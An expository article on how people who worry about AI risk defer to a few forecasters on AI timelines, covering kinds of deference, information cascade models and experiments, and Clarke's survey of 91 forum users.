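# Deference and dissent in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

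## What an AI timeline is, and what it means to defer on one

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when artificial intelligence will reach a stated threshold, such as matching human experts at most intellectual work. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI use timelines to decide what to study, which jobs to take and which projects to fund. Many of them defer to others, taking their dates at least in part from a small number of reports and well-known forecasters. Some members of this community have argued that such deference makes its shared view look better founded than it is. Philosophers and economists have long studied, in other settings, when a person should defer to someone else's opinion and what happens to a group whose members all do so.

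### The distribution behind the year

In conversation, people usually shorten a timeline to its median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have crossed the threshold. The median doesn't show which year is most likely or how uncertain the forecast is. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, had a median of December 2030, about five years away, for AI that matches top human experts on nearly every cognitive task. His single most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

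People who give a timeline may mean the median or the mode, which is the most likely single year and tends to fall earlier. The ordinary average doesn't work because, as the forum note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains, anyone who gives some probability to artificial general intelligence (AGI) never arriving has no finite expected date. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI taking over its own development, 2027 was their mode and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland and colleagues (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers then compared that old mode with the output of a newer model run at median settings. Comparing a mode with a median in this way makes a change of mind look bigger than it was.

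Two people who name the same year may also be forecasting different events. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two later thresholds. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do all white-collar work. On November 10, 2026, they expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

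Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, now puts "AGI" at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Whether he disagrees with Lifland and colleagues depends on what he counts as AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that some people use "timeline" to mean the time until there is an effect in the physical world, until human decisions stop mattering, or until everyone dies. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists using the same words for very different things as a common mistake, along with quoting a date without its error bars.

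### The community

These forecasts circulate mostly among readers of two websites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. LessWrong grew out of an interest in clear reasoning, and much of its discussion is now about AI. The wider community includes research and advocacy groups, such as the AI Futures Project and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It also includes funders such as Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Some of the forecasting came from funders. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote one of the community's best-known timeline reports while at Open Philanthropy. Her "biological anchors" framework estimates when AI developers will be able to afford the computation needed for advanced AI, based on various comparisons with brains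 and evolution.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that community "a small world". METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them.

### Deferring

To defer is to adopt another person's view, or move towards it, because that person holds it and not because of their reasons. A reader who knows only that Cotra is careful, and adopts her date for that reason, is deferring, but a reader who arrives at her date by working through her report and finding the argument sound is not.

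Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about deference on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two grounds for deferring. In epistemic deferring, a person gives someone else's view more weight because the other is in a better position to know, as a patient does with a doctor. This lets people use knowledge they could never gather alone. In deferring to authority, a person goes along with a view because of a social contract, as an employee does with a manager's plan. This lets large groups act together. People defer on AI timelines in both ways. For example, an organisation may ask its staff to plan for AGI by 2030, and an employee who privately expects it in 2045 can do that work in good faith. Cotton-Barratt thinks that groups too shy to ask for this openly tend to coordinate by pressing people to share beliefs, which works less well and does more damage to how people think.

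People also use "defer" for three ways of responding to someone else's probability. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035 and then learns that a respected forecaster gives 60%. She can adopt the forecaster's figure and say 60%. She can move towards it, for instance by averaging the two figures, and say 45%. Or she can treat the forecast as evidence and ask how much more likely the forecaster would be to report 60% if AGI were coming by 2035 than if it were not. If she judges it twice as likely, her odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of about 46%.

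Averaging forecasts and weighing them as evidence give nearly the same answer with one forecaster, but the answers can differ widely with three. Suppose someone's own estimate is 30% and three forecasters each report 60%. An equal average of the four figures is 52.5%, and no average can pass 60%. But if each forecaster has separate evidence, each report doubles her odds, and she ends at 24:7, or 77%. If two of them copied the third, their reports add nothing, and she should be at 46%, as if she had heard only one. So how far she should move depends on whether the forecasts rest on separate evidence.

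Treating an opinion as evidence can also mean discounting it. Lifland recalls that in 2021, when his median for transformative AI was about 2060, he assumed that the people drawn to AI safety leaned towards short timelines. Some borrowing falls between the categories. Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) gives example sentences for people who want to be open about their sources. One speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought hardest about the question. Another has spent half an hour putting his own numbers into her framework and got 2030, but doesn't know whether he accepts its assumptions. Any mistake in the framework would carry over into his estimate, even though he chose the numbers.

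### Peers who disagree

Philosophers have paid most attention to disagreement between equals. Say that Ana gives a 20% chance to AGI by 2035 and Ben gives 60%. They have read the same reports, their records are equally good, and each thinks the other just as likely to be right. If they conciliate, each moves towards the other's estimate, and if they give both estimates equal weight, they end at 40%. If they hold firm, which philosophers call steadfastness, Ana stays at 20% and Ben at 60%.

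The argument for conciliation is that Ana seems to have no reason to prefer her number to Ben's except that it is hers. Defenders of holding firm reply that two people can be equally reliable in general without having reasoned equally well this time. If the evidence supports Ana's 20%, conciliating would move her from the correct answer halfway to Ben's mistaken one. But Ben can use the same argument to defend his number.

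Ana can keep two numbers. Her independent impression is what she would believe if she gave no weight to other people's opinions, though Ben's arguments may still change it if she finds them good. Her all-things-considered view also takes those opinions into account. If she conciliates, her independent impression is 20% and her all-things-considered view is 40%. She can act on the 40% and still tell people about the 20%.

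Forecasters who build models often use "all-things-considered" in a wider sense, to mean their final judgement rather than the model's output. In April 2025, two versions of the model behind *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder". Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for flaws and omissions in the model. He could make that adjustment without deferring to anybody.

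Even careful people lose track of how much of their forecast is deference. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He may have adopted their arguments or only their dates, and it is probably no longer possible to tell which.

### How deferring goes wrong

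Cotton-Barratt lists several ways deferring can go wrong. People may defer to the wrong people. The expert may not know the asker's situation, or may be unable to pass on enough detail. In the extreme case, the asker has only read an article and guesses what the expert would say. Deferring can also slow learning, because people who act on their own models find out sooner where those models fail. But he thinks some deferring helps beginners, especially in deciding what to pay attention to.

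Deference can also muddle belief. People forget that they took a view from someone else, treat it as established, and fail to notice when they know enough to drop it. Staff may come to believe an assumption that their manager set only for planning. A junior person may adopt a high-status person's opinions because they bring acceptance, and can always say, truthfully, that the high-status person probably knows more.

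Deference causes further problems when a whole community defers and the people at the top of the chain are themselves partly deferring. Nobody can tell how many people reached a view independently, and membership may come to depend on holding it. New evidence also spreads slowly. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz quotes him, Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Anyone who had taken 2030 from him in the summer, and anyone who had taken it from them, was left with a date that Lifland had given up. Cotton-Barratt is more comfortable when a group openly defers to a single source, such as one expert report or a prediction market, because everyone can then see that it is deferring and to what.

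A group can lose information even when each member defers sensibly. Suppose Clara's forecasts typically miss by four years and David's by eight, and that their errors are unrelated. David can halve his typical error by replacing his date with Clara's. But a newcomer who heard both original dates could reduce the typical error to about 3.6 years by giving Clara's date four fifths of the weight and David's one fifth. If David only repeats Clara's date, the newcomer can do no better than four years.

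David could instead work out that weighted average himself and report it. His date would then reflect everything he and Clara know, and be as accurate as he can make it. But if the newcomer takes his date for independent work and combines it with Clara's, she will count Clara's evidence twice and think her typical error is about 2.7 years when it is really about 3.7. Clarke fears something like this has already happened with AI timelines. He suspects that people treat each other's dates as independent when nearly all the knowledge comes from perhaps ten people, and he puts overconfidence first on his list of likely effects. In the extreme case, an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and their own evidence stops reaching anyone else.

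### Why AI timelines invite deference

Few people specialise in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, and checking their work is laborious, so a reader who can't judge it for herself is choosing whom to trust. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used five simple extrapolations and a larger simulation model for their November 2026 update, and warned that they might have made modelling errors because they were in a hurry. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had described the "huge weaknesses" of their older method, which extrapolated METR's time horizons. These measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

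Some of the evidence is not public either. The largest influence on the November update was a METR report that estimated Anthropic was making progress roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. A reader who adopts the new AI Futures dates is therefore relying on forecasters who relied on METR, whose estimate rests on data outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI published fuller data soon afterwards and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

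Feedback on timeline forecasts comes slowly, and people can dispute what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. But a person can also expect human-level AI later because she thinks benchmarks are a weak guide to it, so high scores need not change her forecast much.

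This may be changing. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters built their models without real-world data, and that records of internal use at OpenAI and Google now show AI managing much shorter tasks than the influential forecasts imply. Forecasts for 2027 can also be checked fairly soon. But a 35–65% chance is compatible with either outcome, so one result will be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

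Meanwhile people have to make choices that depend on the answer. Someone deciding this year whether to begin a five-year doctorate needs a date now, and may not have months to build a model. Cotton-Barratt thinks deferring makes sense when a question matters and the person has no ambition to master it. He also recommends it to beginners in any field with roughly agreed measures of progress, but says he is more confused about what to advise in fields without them. AI forecasting seems to be one of those fields, since forecasters can't agree on whether benchmarks or office records show how close AGI is.

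## How an information cascade forms and how a dissenter can break it

People who can't check a forecaster's work can still look at what others have concluded. Two 1992 papers showed how a long line of people can do this sensibly and all end up wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch gave the information cascade its name in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

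### Four people in a line

In the simplest version of the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. At the start, adopting is as likely to be right as wrong. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Each person also sees what everyone before her chose, but not their signals. Nobody gains anything from agreeing with the others.

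Suppose Erin, Farid, Grace and Hugo decide, in that order, whether to plan for AGI by 2035. Each has a signal that is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

Erin has only her own signal, so she follows it. If it points to yes, she plans for AGI by 2035, and everyone behind her can work out what her signal was.

If Farid's signal also points to yes, he makes the same choice. If it points to no, it cancels Erin's and leaves him at 50%, so he flips a coin.

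Suppose Farid chooses yes. Grace knows that he either had a yes signal or had a no signal and flipped a coin. If AGI is coming by 2035, the chance of a yes from Erin is 0.7. The chance of a yes from Farid is then 0.85, which is the 0.7 chance of a yes signal plus half the 0.3 chance of a no signal. The chance that both choose yes is therefore 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595. If AGI is not coming by 2035, that chance is 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. So the two choices make the odds about 3 to 1 in favour, a probability of 75%. If Grace's own signal is no, her odds drop to about 1.3 to 1, or 57%. That is still more than half, so she chooses yes whichever signal she has. This starts a cascade, because her choice no longer depends on her own evidence.

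Hugo learns nothing from Grace's choice, so he faces the same 3-to-1 odds that she did. He copies as well, and so does everyone after him.

If Farid had chosen no instead, Grace could have been sure that his signal was no. The two signals would have cancelled, and she would have been in Erin's position, with only her own signal to go on. Each new pair of people therefore has the same chance of starting a cascade. For signals that are right with probability *p*, a pair starts a correct cascade with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2, a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, and none with probability *p*(1 − *p*). With signals that are right 70% of the time, the chances build up like this:

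| People who have chosen | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.720 | 0.236 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.0004 |

In this model a cascade never ends by itself, so about a quarter of all lines stay wrong forever. A person who uses only her own signal is right 70% of the time, and someone at the end of even a very long line is right only 75% of the time. If 101 people instead wrote down their signals without seeing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only a little more than once in 100,000 tries. A line of 101 people has just as much evidence, but almost all of it stays private. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that if people follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced, fewer than four on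 average act on their own evidence before a cascade starts, even when signals are barely better than a coin toss.

### What copying costs the people behind

Banerjee illustrates the loss with two restaurants. A hundred people start out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Ninety-nine of them then get signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The next person's signal for B cancels the first person's, so he relies on the initial 51% and goes to A too. His choice gives the people behind him no new information, so all hundred end up at A, even though their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

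If the second diner had always followed his own signal, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant. She would then have followed her own signal to B, and everyone else would have followed her. Banerjee calls the harm a copier does to the people behind him the "herd externality". The copier has no reason to take this harm into account, because copying is the best choice for him.

One dissenter can break a cascade because so little evidence holds it in place. However many people have joined, the cascade still rests on the choices of the few who acted before it began. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single piece of public news can break it, even if that news is slightly weaker than one person's private signal. They also calculated how often a line of 1,000 people, whose private signals are right 75% of the time, ends in the correct cascade. It does so 81% of the time without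 public news, 86% with an average of one public signal along the way, and 98% with an average of ten.

A well-informed person who arrives late can also break a cascade, because she has more reason to trust her own evidence. But public news that comes before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because they may then learn less from the early choices about the early choosers' private evidence.

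### Overconfident people

Copying is in each person's own interest, so a group may need members who misjudge that interest to break a cascade. In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, Bernardo and Welch (2001) use "entrepreneurs" to mean people who overestimate the quality of their own information. Entrepreneurs ignore the herd, so their actions reveal their private information to everyone else. They also make more mistakes and, in the model, die more often. Bernardo and Welch wanted to explain why overconfidence persists even though it harms the people who have it.

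A little overconfidence can help the people who choose later. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives the example of a person in Farid's position who thinks his signal is very slightly better than it is. When his signal conflicts with Erin's, he follows his own instead of flipping a coin. He is as likely to be right either way, but Grace can now infer his signal from his choice. In the 70% case, this change cuts the chance that the line ends up wrong from 25% to about 19%. If everyone whose evidence is balanced does the same, the chance falls to about 16%.

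Dissenting from a cascade that has already begun makes the dissenter less likely to be right. Suppose Grace always follows her own signal, and the people behind her know it. Erin and Farid have chosen yes, and Grace chooses no. The odds in favor of yes drop to 1.3 to 1, close enough to even that Hugo's own signal decides his choice again. Averaged over all possible signals, her doing this reduces the chance that the line ends up wrong from 25% to 18%. Grace is right 70% of the time, compared with 74% if she copied whenever that was the better bet.

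This works only if Hugo understands what Grace is doing. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that when someone makes a choice that her evidence could not justify, the people after her act as if she had made the expected choice. If Hugo treats Grace's no this way, he learns nothing from her signal and the cascade continues.

Too much dissent does harm. If everyone ignored everyone else, all the evidence would be in the open but nobody would use it, and each person would be right 70% of the time, compared with the 75% that people eventually reach by copying. The best number of dissenters is somewhere between none and everyone. Bernardo and Welch find that it depends on, among other things, the size of the group and how overconfident the entrepreneurs are.

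Dissent helps more in a larger group, because dissenters lower their own chance of being right but everyone after them benefits. Suppose the first eleven people follow their own signals and everyone else then takes the majority view, which is right 92% of the time. In a group of 1,000, this raises the average person's chance of being right from 75% to about 92%. In a group of twelve, only one person benefits, and the average falls from about 74% to 72%. Timing also matters, because after a hundred people have openly followed their own signals, one more dissenter gives up an almost certainly right answer and adds almost nothing to what the group knows.

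Groups can also get the benefit without overconfidence. Banerjee suggests hiding the early choices so that the first few people rely only on their own signals. He thinks everyone might agree to this before learning their place in line. A larger reward for whoever finds the right answer first, as in academic research, also discourages copying, but in his model people still join the herd once it is big enough.

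It may also help if people slightly underrate each other's information. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) examines people who judge their own signals correctly but underestimate the quality of everyone else's. Mild condescension improves the group's results, because people's choices then reveal more of what they know. Strong condescension worsens them, as does overrating other people's information. Geoffrey Miller described a stronger reaction than condescension in a reply to Clarke's post on AI timelines. He worries that people in the AI safety community dismiss critics such as Gary Marcus, who doubts that deep learning can lead to AGI, and may even respond by expecting AGI sooner.

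### Do people copy as the model predicts?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a 1997 laboratory experiment. They chose at random between an urn holding two light balls and one dark ball and an urn holding one light and two dark. Six participants took turns to look privately at a ball from the chosen urn and then guess publicly which urn it was, earning money if they were right. Each draw had a two-in-three chance of indicating the correct urn, so two matching early guesses could outweigh what a later participant had seen. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses leaned far enough one way. In some cascades, unlucky early draws started a run of wrong guesses that later, more typical draws did not correct.

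Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades. They added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with each other, modelled on proceedings where people have an incentive to make their reports match.

These experiments show that people sometimes copy others against their own evidence, but not whether they do it as often as they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments to estimate when copying was the better choice. When going against their own signal would have earned them more, participants did so less than half the time. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, though any odds better than even should have been enough. An earlier version of the analysis (Weizsäcker, 2008) reported that participants in these situations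 earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that he had mistakenly estimated the reliability of the signals from the draws in the experiments, even though the participants knew the true probabilities. In four of the experimental set-ups, his method could imply that the first person in line should go against her own signal, although she had nobody to copy.

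Ziegelmeyer and colleagues redid Weizsäcker's analysis with the true probabilities, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95% of their data was the same as his. When participants should have copied, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They tended to switch to copying when the chance that it was right reached 61%, rather than 68%. They earned 87% of the best possible amount when they should have copied, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. The three researchers also ran their own experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias towards one's own signal nearly disappeared.

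So the bias is probably real but smaller than Weizsäcker thought. It may even help the group, since people who trust their own signals a little too much reveal them to those who come later. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) makes this point about experimental participants who depart from rational behaviour. But these participants had a clear signal and knew exactly how reliable it was. Someone who has spent half an hour thinking about AGI has little idea how reliable her impression is, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether she would copy others too much or too little.

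### Which conditions hold for AI timelines

The model depends on several conditions:

- People's public choices are too coarse to show what each of them knows.
- Their reasons stay hidden.
- They can see what others chose before them.
- Nobody who comes later has much better evidence.
- Little new public evidence arrives.

People who talk about AI timelines can escape the first condition, because they can give a date or a whole distribution. Banerjee describes a variant of his model in which each person has a noisy estimate of some quantity, sees the earlier guesses and announces her own best guess. The guesses then converge on the truth. Suppose that Erin's evidence points to 2035 and she says so. Farid's evidence is equally good and points to 2045, so he combines the two and says 2040. If Grace knows that he averaged them, she can work out that his own evidence pointed to 2045, and no information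 is lost. But if she thinks 2040 reflects only his own evidence, she will count Erin's evidence twice.

People also learn from each other's decisions, which carry much less information than a forecast distribution. One student who expects AGI in 2032 and another who expects it in 2038 may both drop out of a five-year doctorate. A third student who sees them leave learns only that both thought the degree wasn't worth finishing. Decisions about jobs and grants are similarly coarse signals, so a cascade seems more likely in what people do than in the dates they publish.

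The reasons behind the leading forecasts are mostly public, and a cascade can't lock in if people see each other's evidence as well as their choices. Someone who copies others still adds her own evidence to what everyone can see, and enough contrary evidence will eventually change people's minds. Agreement alone is not a sign of a cascade, since people who share all their evidence also tend to agree.

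But the reasons often get lost as a forecast spreads. Evan Gaensbauer, another commenter on Clarke's post, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted thought so. He asked some of those trusted people, who said they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later, but almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning.

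Someone who hears the reasons for a forecast may still be deferring. A commenter called Emrik pointed out that people can think they are responding to a technical argument when they are mostly responding to the person who made it. Clarke, who surveyed people about whom they defer to on timelines, admitted that he had often made this mistake. People may also hear only one side, because someone who gives them the arguments for an early date may never mention the arguments against it.

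People usually know when a forecast came out, but not what its author had read or whom she had talked to. A cascade doesn't require them to know the full order of choices. In the simple model, they only need to know how many more people have chosen yes than no. But not knowing who copied whom can make them overconfident. Hugo, who understands how the line works, never goes above 75% based on other people's choices, even if a hundred people have chosen yes. Someone who mistook ten yes choices for ten separate judgements would be 99.98% sure. Clarke's worry about overconfidence concerns this kind of miscounting, which can happen without a strict cascade and even when everyone states a full distribution. It can also happen when people keep averaging their views with those of their contacts, which is closer to how a community talks than a line in which each person chooses once.

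Forecasters' evidence varies in quality, and the order in which they speak matters. In the model, if the best-informed person speaks first, everyone after her copies her. Suppose her signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. The whole line will then be right 71% of the time, however long it gets. If her signal were right only 69% of the time, the next person would rely on his own, and those after him would learn from two signals instead of one. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least informed to choose first, though they doubt that this would happen by itself. With AI timelines, detailed early reports by specialists are likely to lead later forecasters to copy them instead of adding their own evidence.

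In the model, everyone also receives a signal without effort, but forming an independent view of AI timelines can take weeks. According to the 2021 survey of cascade research, people are less willing to gather their own information when they can learn from others. In that case, a newcomer who copies a date has no private evidence to suppress. A group can lose more this way than through a cascade, since even open discussion can't recover evidence that nobody collected.

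New public evidence about AI, such as benchmark scores, company data and new models, arrives all the time. If a community's shared date rested only on a cascade, even fairly weak news should move it. Conformity that comes from social pressure, by contrast, becomes harder to break as more people join. But people who defer to no one also change their dates when the evidence changes, so a date that moves quickly doesn't show that there was a cascade. If the date stayed the same despite strong contrary evidence, that would suggest that something other than a cascade was keeping people from changing it, such as social pressure or an argument they still found convincing.

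## Whom people say they defer to on AI timelines

When many people forecast the same date, or change their forecasts quickly, that alone doesn't show how much they are copying others. One way to find out is to ask them whose views they have adopted. Sam Clarke, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, did this in October 2022 with a short survey attached to a forum post explaining why he worried about people adopting others' timelines.

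Clarke wrote that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines and to have something to say in reply. He suspected that few of those who replied had put in the effort to form an independent impression, and he didn't often hear anyone explain how they had reached their date. His figure of ten people behind the community's knowledge was an illustration, and the only evidence he gave was his own impression of how people talk.

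Clarke uses "overconfidence" to mean that people's dates are too resilient, so they move too little when new evidence arrives. Someone might mistake ten repetitions of one opinion for ten separate judgements, each right 70% of the time. An equally good judgement on the other side would then lower her confidence only from 99.98% to 99.95%. If she had counted the opinion once, the contrary judgement would have lowered it from 70% to 50%.

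Repetition may also convince a whole community that it has more or less answered the question. People who mostly talk to each other may end up with similar dates for no good reason, although Clarke adds that this isn't always bad, because different groups then do serious work on different assumptions. He also thinks that people who never discuss how they defer never have to check whether they do it sensibly.

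Clarke asked people who don't have time to form their own view to say whom they defer to and how, and to ask others the same. In one of his model answers, the speaker admits to having no independent view and not knowing whom to defer to. Evan Gaensbauer replied that he had spent a year asking people online where their timelines came from. He said they rarely named anyone, and some said only that they had heard a lot of people say it. He thought the problem could be much worse than Clarke supposed.

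### What 91 forum users answered

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Respondents named the people or sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Many named themselves, meaning that they relied on their independent impression.

Respondents named Cotra and themselves most, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came four people:

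- Kokotajlo
- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy

Respondents named each of these four at least about twice as often as anyone lower on the list. They named no one outside the four more than about a quarter as often as Cotra.

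Five people therefore ranked well above every other outside source, which fits the worry that beliefs about timelines come from only a few people. But Clarke commented that respondents named a greater variety of people than he expected, and that more of them named themselves. Fewer than he expected relied on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, or on Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers. He was glad that few relied on the surveys, because many of the researchers surveyed seemed to hold inconsistent views and forecasting AGI isn't their job. He also concluded that someone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than he had thought.

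Clarke and McCaffary also tried a second way of counting. They gave a source 3 points for each respondent who put it first, 2 for each who put it second and 1 for each who put it third. The order changed a little, but the same names stayed at the top. They then grouped sources whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments:

| Group | Answers in it |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano, the biological anchors report |
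| MIRI | MIRI, Yudkowsky |
| Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo |
| Inside view | The respondent's own impression |
| Everyone else | All other answers, including Metaculus |

McCaffary's *AI timelines deference*, which documents the code, cites writing a report together and repeatedly expressing similar views in public as signs that sources have highly correlated views. These signs are reasonable, but they don't measure how much the views overlap. Two people can reach similar views independently, and two who wrote a report together may still disagree about the date. A respondent who named Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky added three answers to the Open Philanthropy group, but may have had the equivalent of nearly three independent sources or little more than one.

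### How far to trust the ranking

Clarke warns that the 91 respondents probably don't represent forum users in general, or even the people who discuss timelines and act on them. They came to the survey through a post that urged people to name their sources, so they were probably better than most at naming one. The survey probably missed many of the people who worried Clarke most, those who know only that lots of people expect AGI soon. They have no name to write down, and they are especially likely to count one opinion many times.

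The post may also have prompted some answers, because its sample statements mention Cotra and her biological anchors framework, and its acknowledgements thank Kokotajlo. The results don't show how much difference this made.

Respondents also had a reason to claim a view of their own. Clarke suspected that people with inside views were keener to respond because having one is "cool". A commenter, jtm, thought anonymity wouldn't solve the problem because people may not want to admit, even to themselves, that they lack a view. If so, the results might show only whom people *claim* to defer to.

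The survey also did not ask for reasons or for the sources that people reject. In his reply to Clarke, Geoffrey Miller named several fields that he thinks the community may be ignoring, including cognitive science, software engineering and the history of technology. If he is right, the community's dates are alike partly because its members don't read people in those fields, and a list of trusted names can't show that.

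A ranking also leaves out how much weight a person gives each source. Suppose Ines and Jakob both rank Cotra first and Karnofsky second. A January 2023 review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives Cotra's median as 2040 and Karnofsky's as 2060. If Ines relies almost entirely on Cotra, her median will be close to 2040. If Jakob trusts the two equally and averages their probabilities, his will be a little before 2050.

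For the same review, eight of Epoch AI's staff gave numerical weights to five forecasts based on judgement instead of an explicit model. On average, they gave 40% of the weight to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, 23% to Metaculus, 17% to Cotra, 12% to Karnofsky and 8% to a 2022 survey of AI researchers. Individual weights for Cotra ranged from 5% to 47%. Vasco Grilo pointed out in a comment to Clarke that Epoch had put less weight on Cotra, and more on Samotsvety and Metaculus, than the forum users had.

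The comparison is rough because the staff were judging how well calibrated each forecaster was likely to be, rather than reporting whose date they had adopted. They also chose from a fixed list that left out Kokotajlo, because he had not explained his forecast in as much detail.

But their weights do offer a way to check the 3-2-1 score. One staff member gave Samotsvety 55%, Metaculus 16% and Cotra 15%. The score would turn these into 3, 2 and 1 points, as if Metaculus mattered twice as much as Cotra to someone who trusted them almost equally. Across all eight people, though, such errors mostly cancel. If each person's top three sources get 3, 2 and 1 points, with ties sharing the points, the results come close to the average weights:

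| Source | Average weight | Share of 3-2-1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 40% | 43% |
| Metaculus | 23% | 25% |
| Cotra | 17% | 19% |
| Karnofsky | 12% | 9% |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 8% | 4% |

So the missing weights probably didn't distort the forum users' overall ranking much, although eight colleagues choosing among five sources are an easier case than 91 strangers who could name anyone.

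A more serious problem is that the people respondents named may themselves defer. Clarke suspects that some of the sources under "everyone else" do, in which case there is more deference than the results suggest. Epoch AI likewise cautions that forecasters who rely on judgement may be using the published models as inputs. Metaculus's AGI forecast combined the predictions of 314 people, but some of them had probably read Cotra's report, so their predictions may not have been independent. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in Epoch's review, and Cotra got her 2040 median by revising the assumptions in her own earlier model. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Metaculus might therefore be relying largely on one framework for all three.

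### Deferring by way of arguments

The answer "myself" is the hardest to interpret. Clarke says the line between deferring and having an independent impression is vague, and asks how long someone must spend examining an assumption before her view of it counts as her own. Respondents probably drew the line in different places. Someone who had built a model might honestly have answered "myself", and so might someone who had some objections to published forecasts, a few strong intuitions and a general sense of what her friends expected.

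Some of those who answered "myself" may also have been deferring without knowing it, as Emrik warned in reply to Clarke, by giving an argument more weight than it warranted because of who made it. They could check by asking whether the same argument from a stranger would have changed their view as much.

Friends can mislead someone who judges every argument correctly, because they choose which arguments she hears. Suppose there are ten good arguments about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, five on each side, and each should double the odds in its own direction. If she starts at 50% and hears all ten, she should stay there. If a friend who expects AGI soon passes on only the five in favour, and she takes them at face value, she reaches odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. She is then nearly certain only because of what her friend believes, even though she checked each argument herself. To correct for this,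 she would have to estimate how many arguments her friend left out.

Emrik suggests asking whether the speaker would have mentioned the counterarguments, and how one came to be in the conversation. Asking experts doesn't remove the problem. String theorists know the most about whether string theory is true, but people who doubted it mostly wouldn't have become string theorists. Emrik also cites a survey in which 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all the philosophers who responded. Some of the gap may come from their expertise, and some from religious people being more likely to choose the subject. Asking AI safety researchers whether advanced AI is coming soon raises the same problem, since a person who thought it was a century away would have had less reason to join them.

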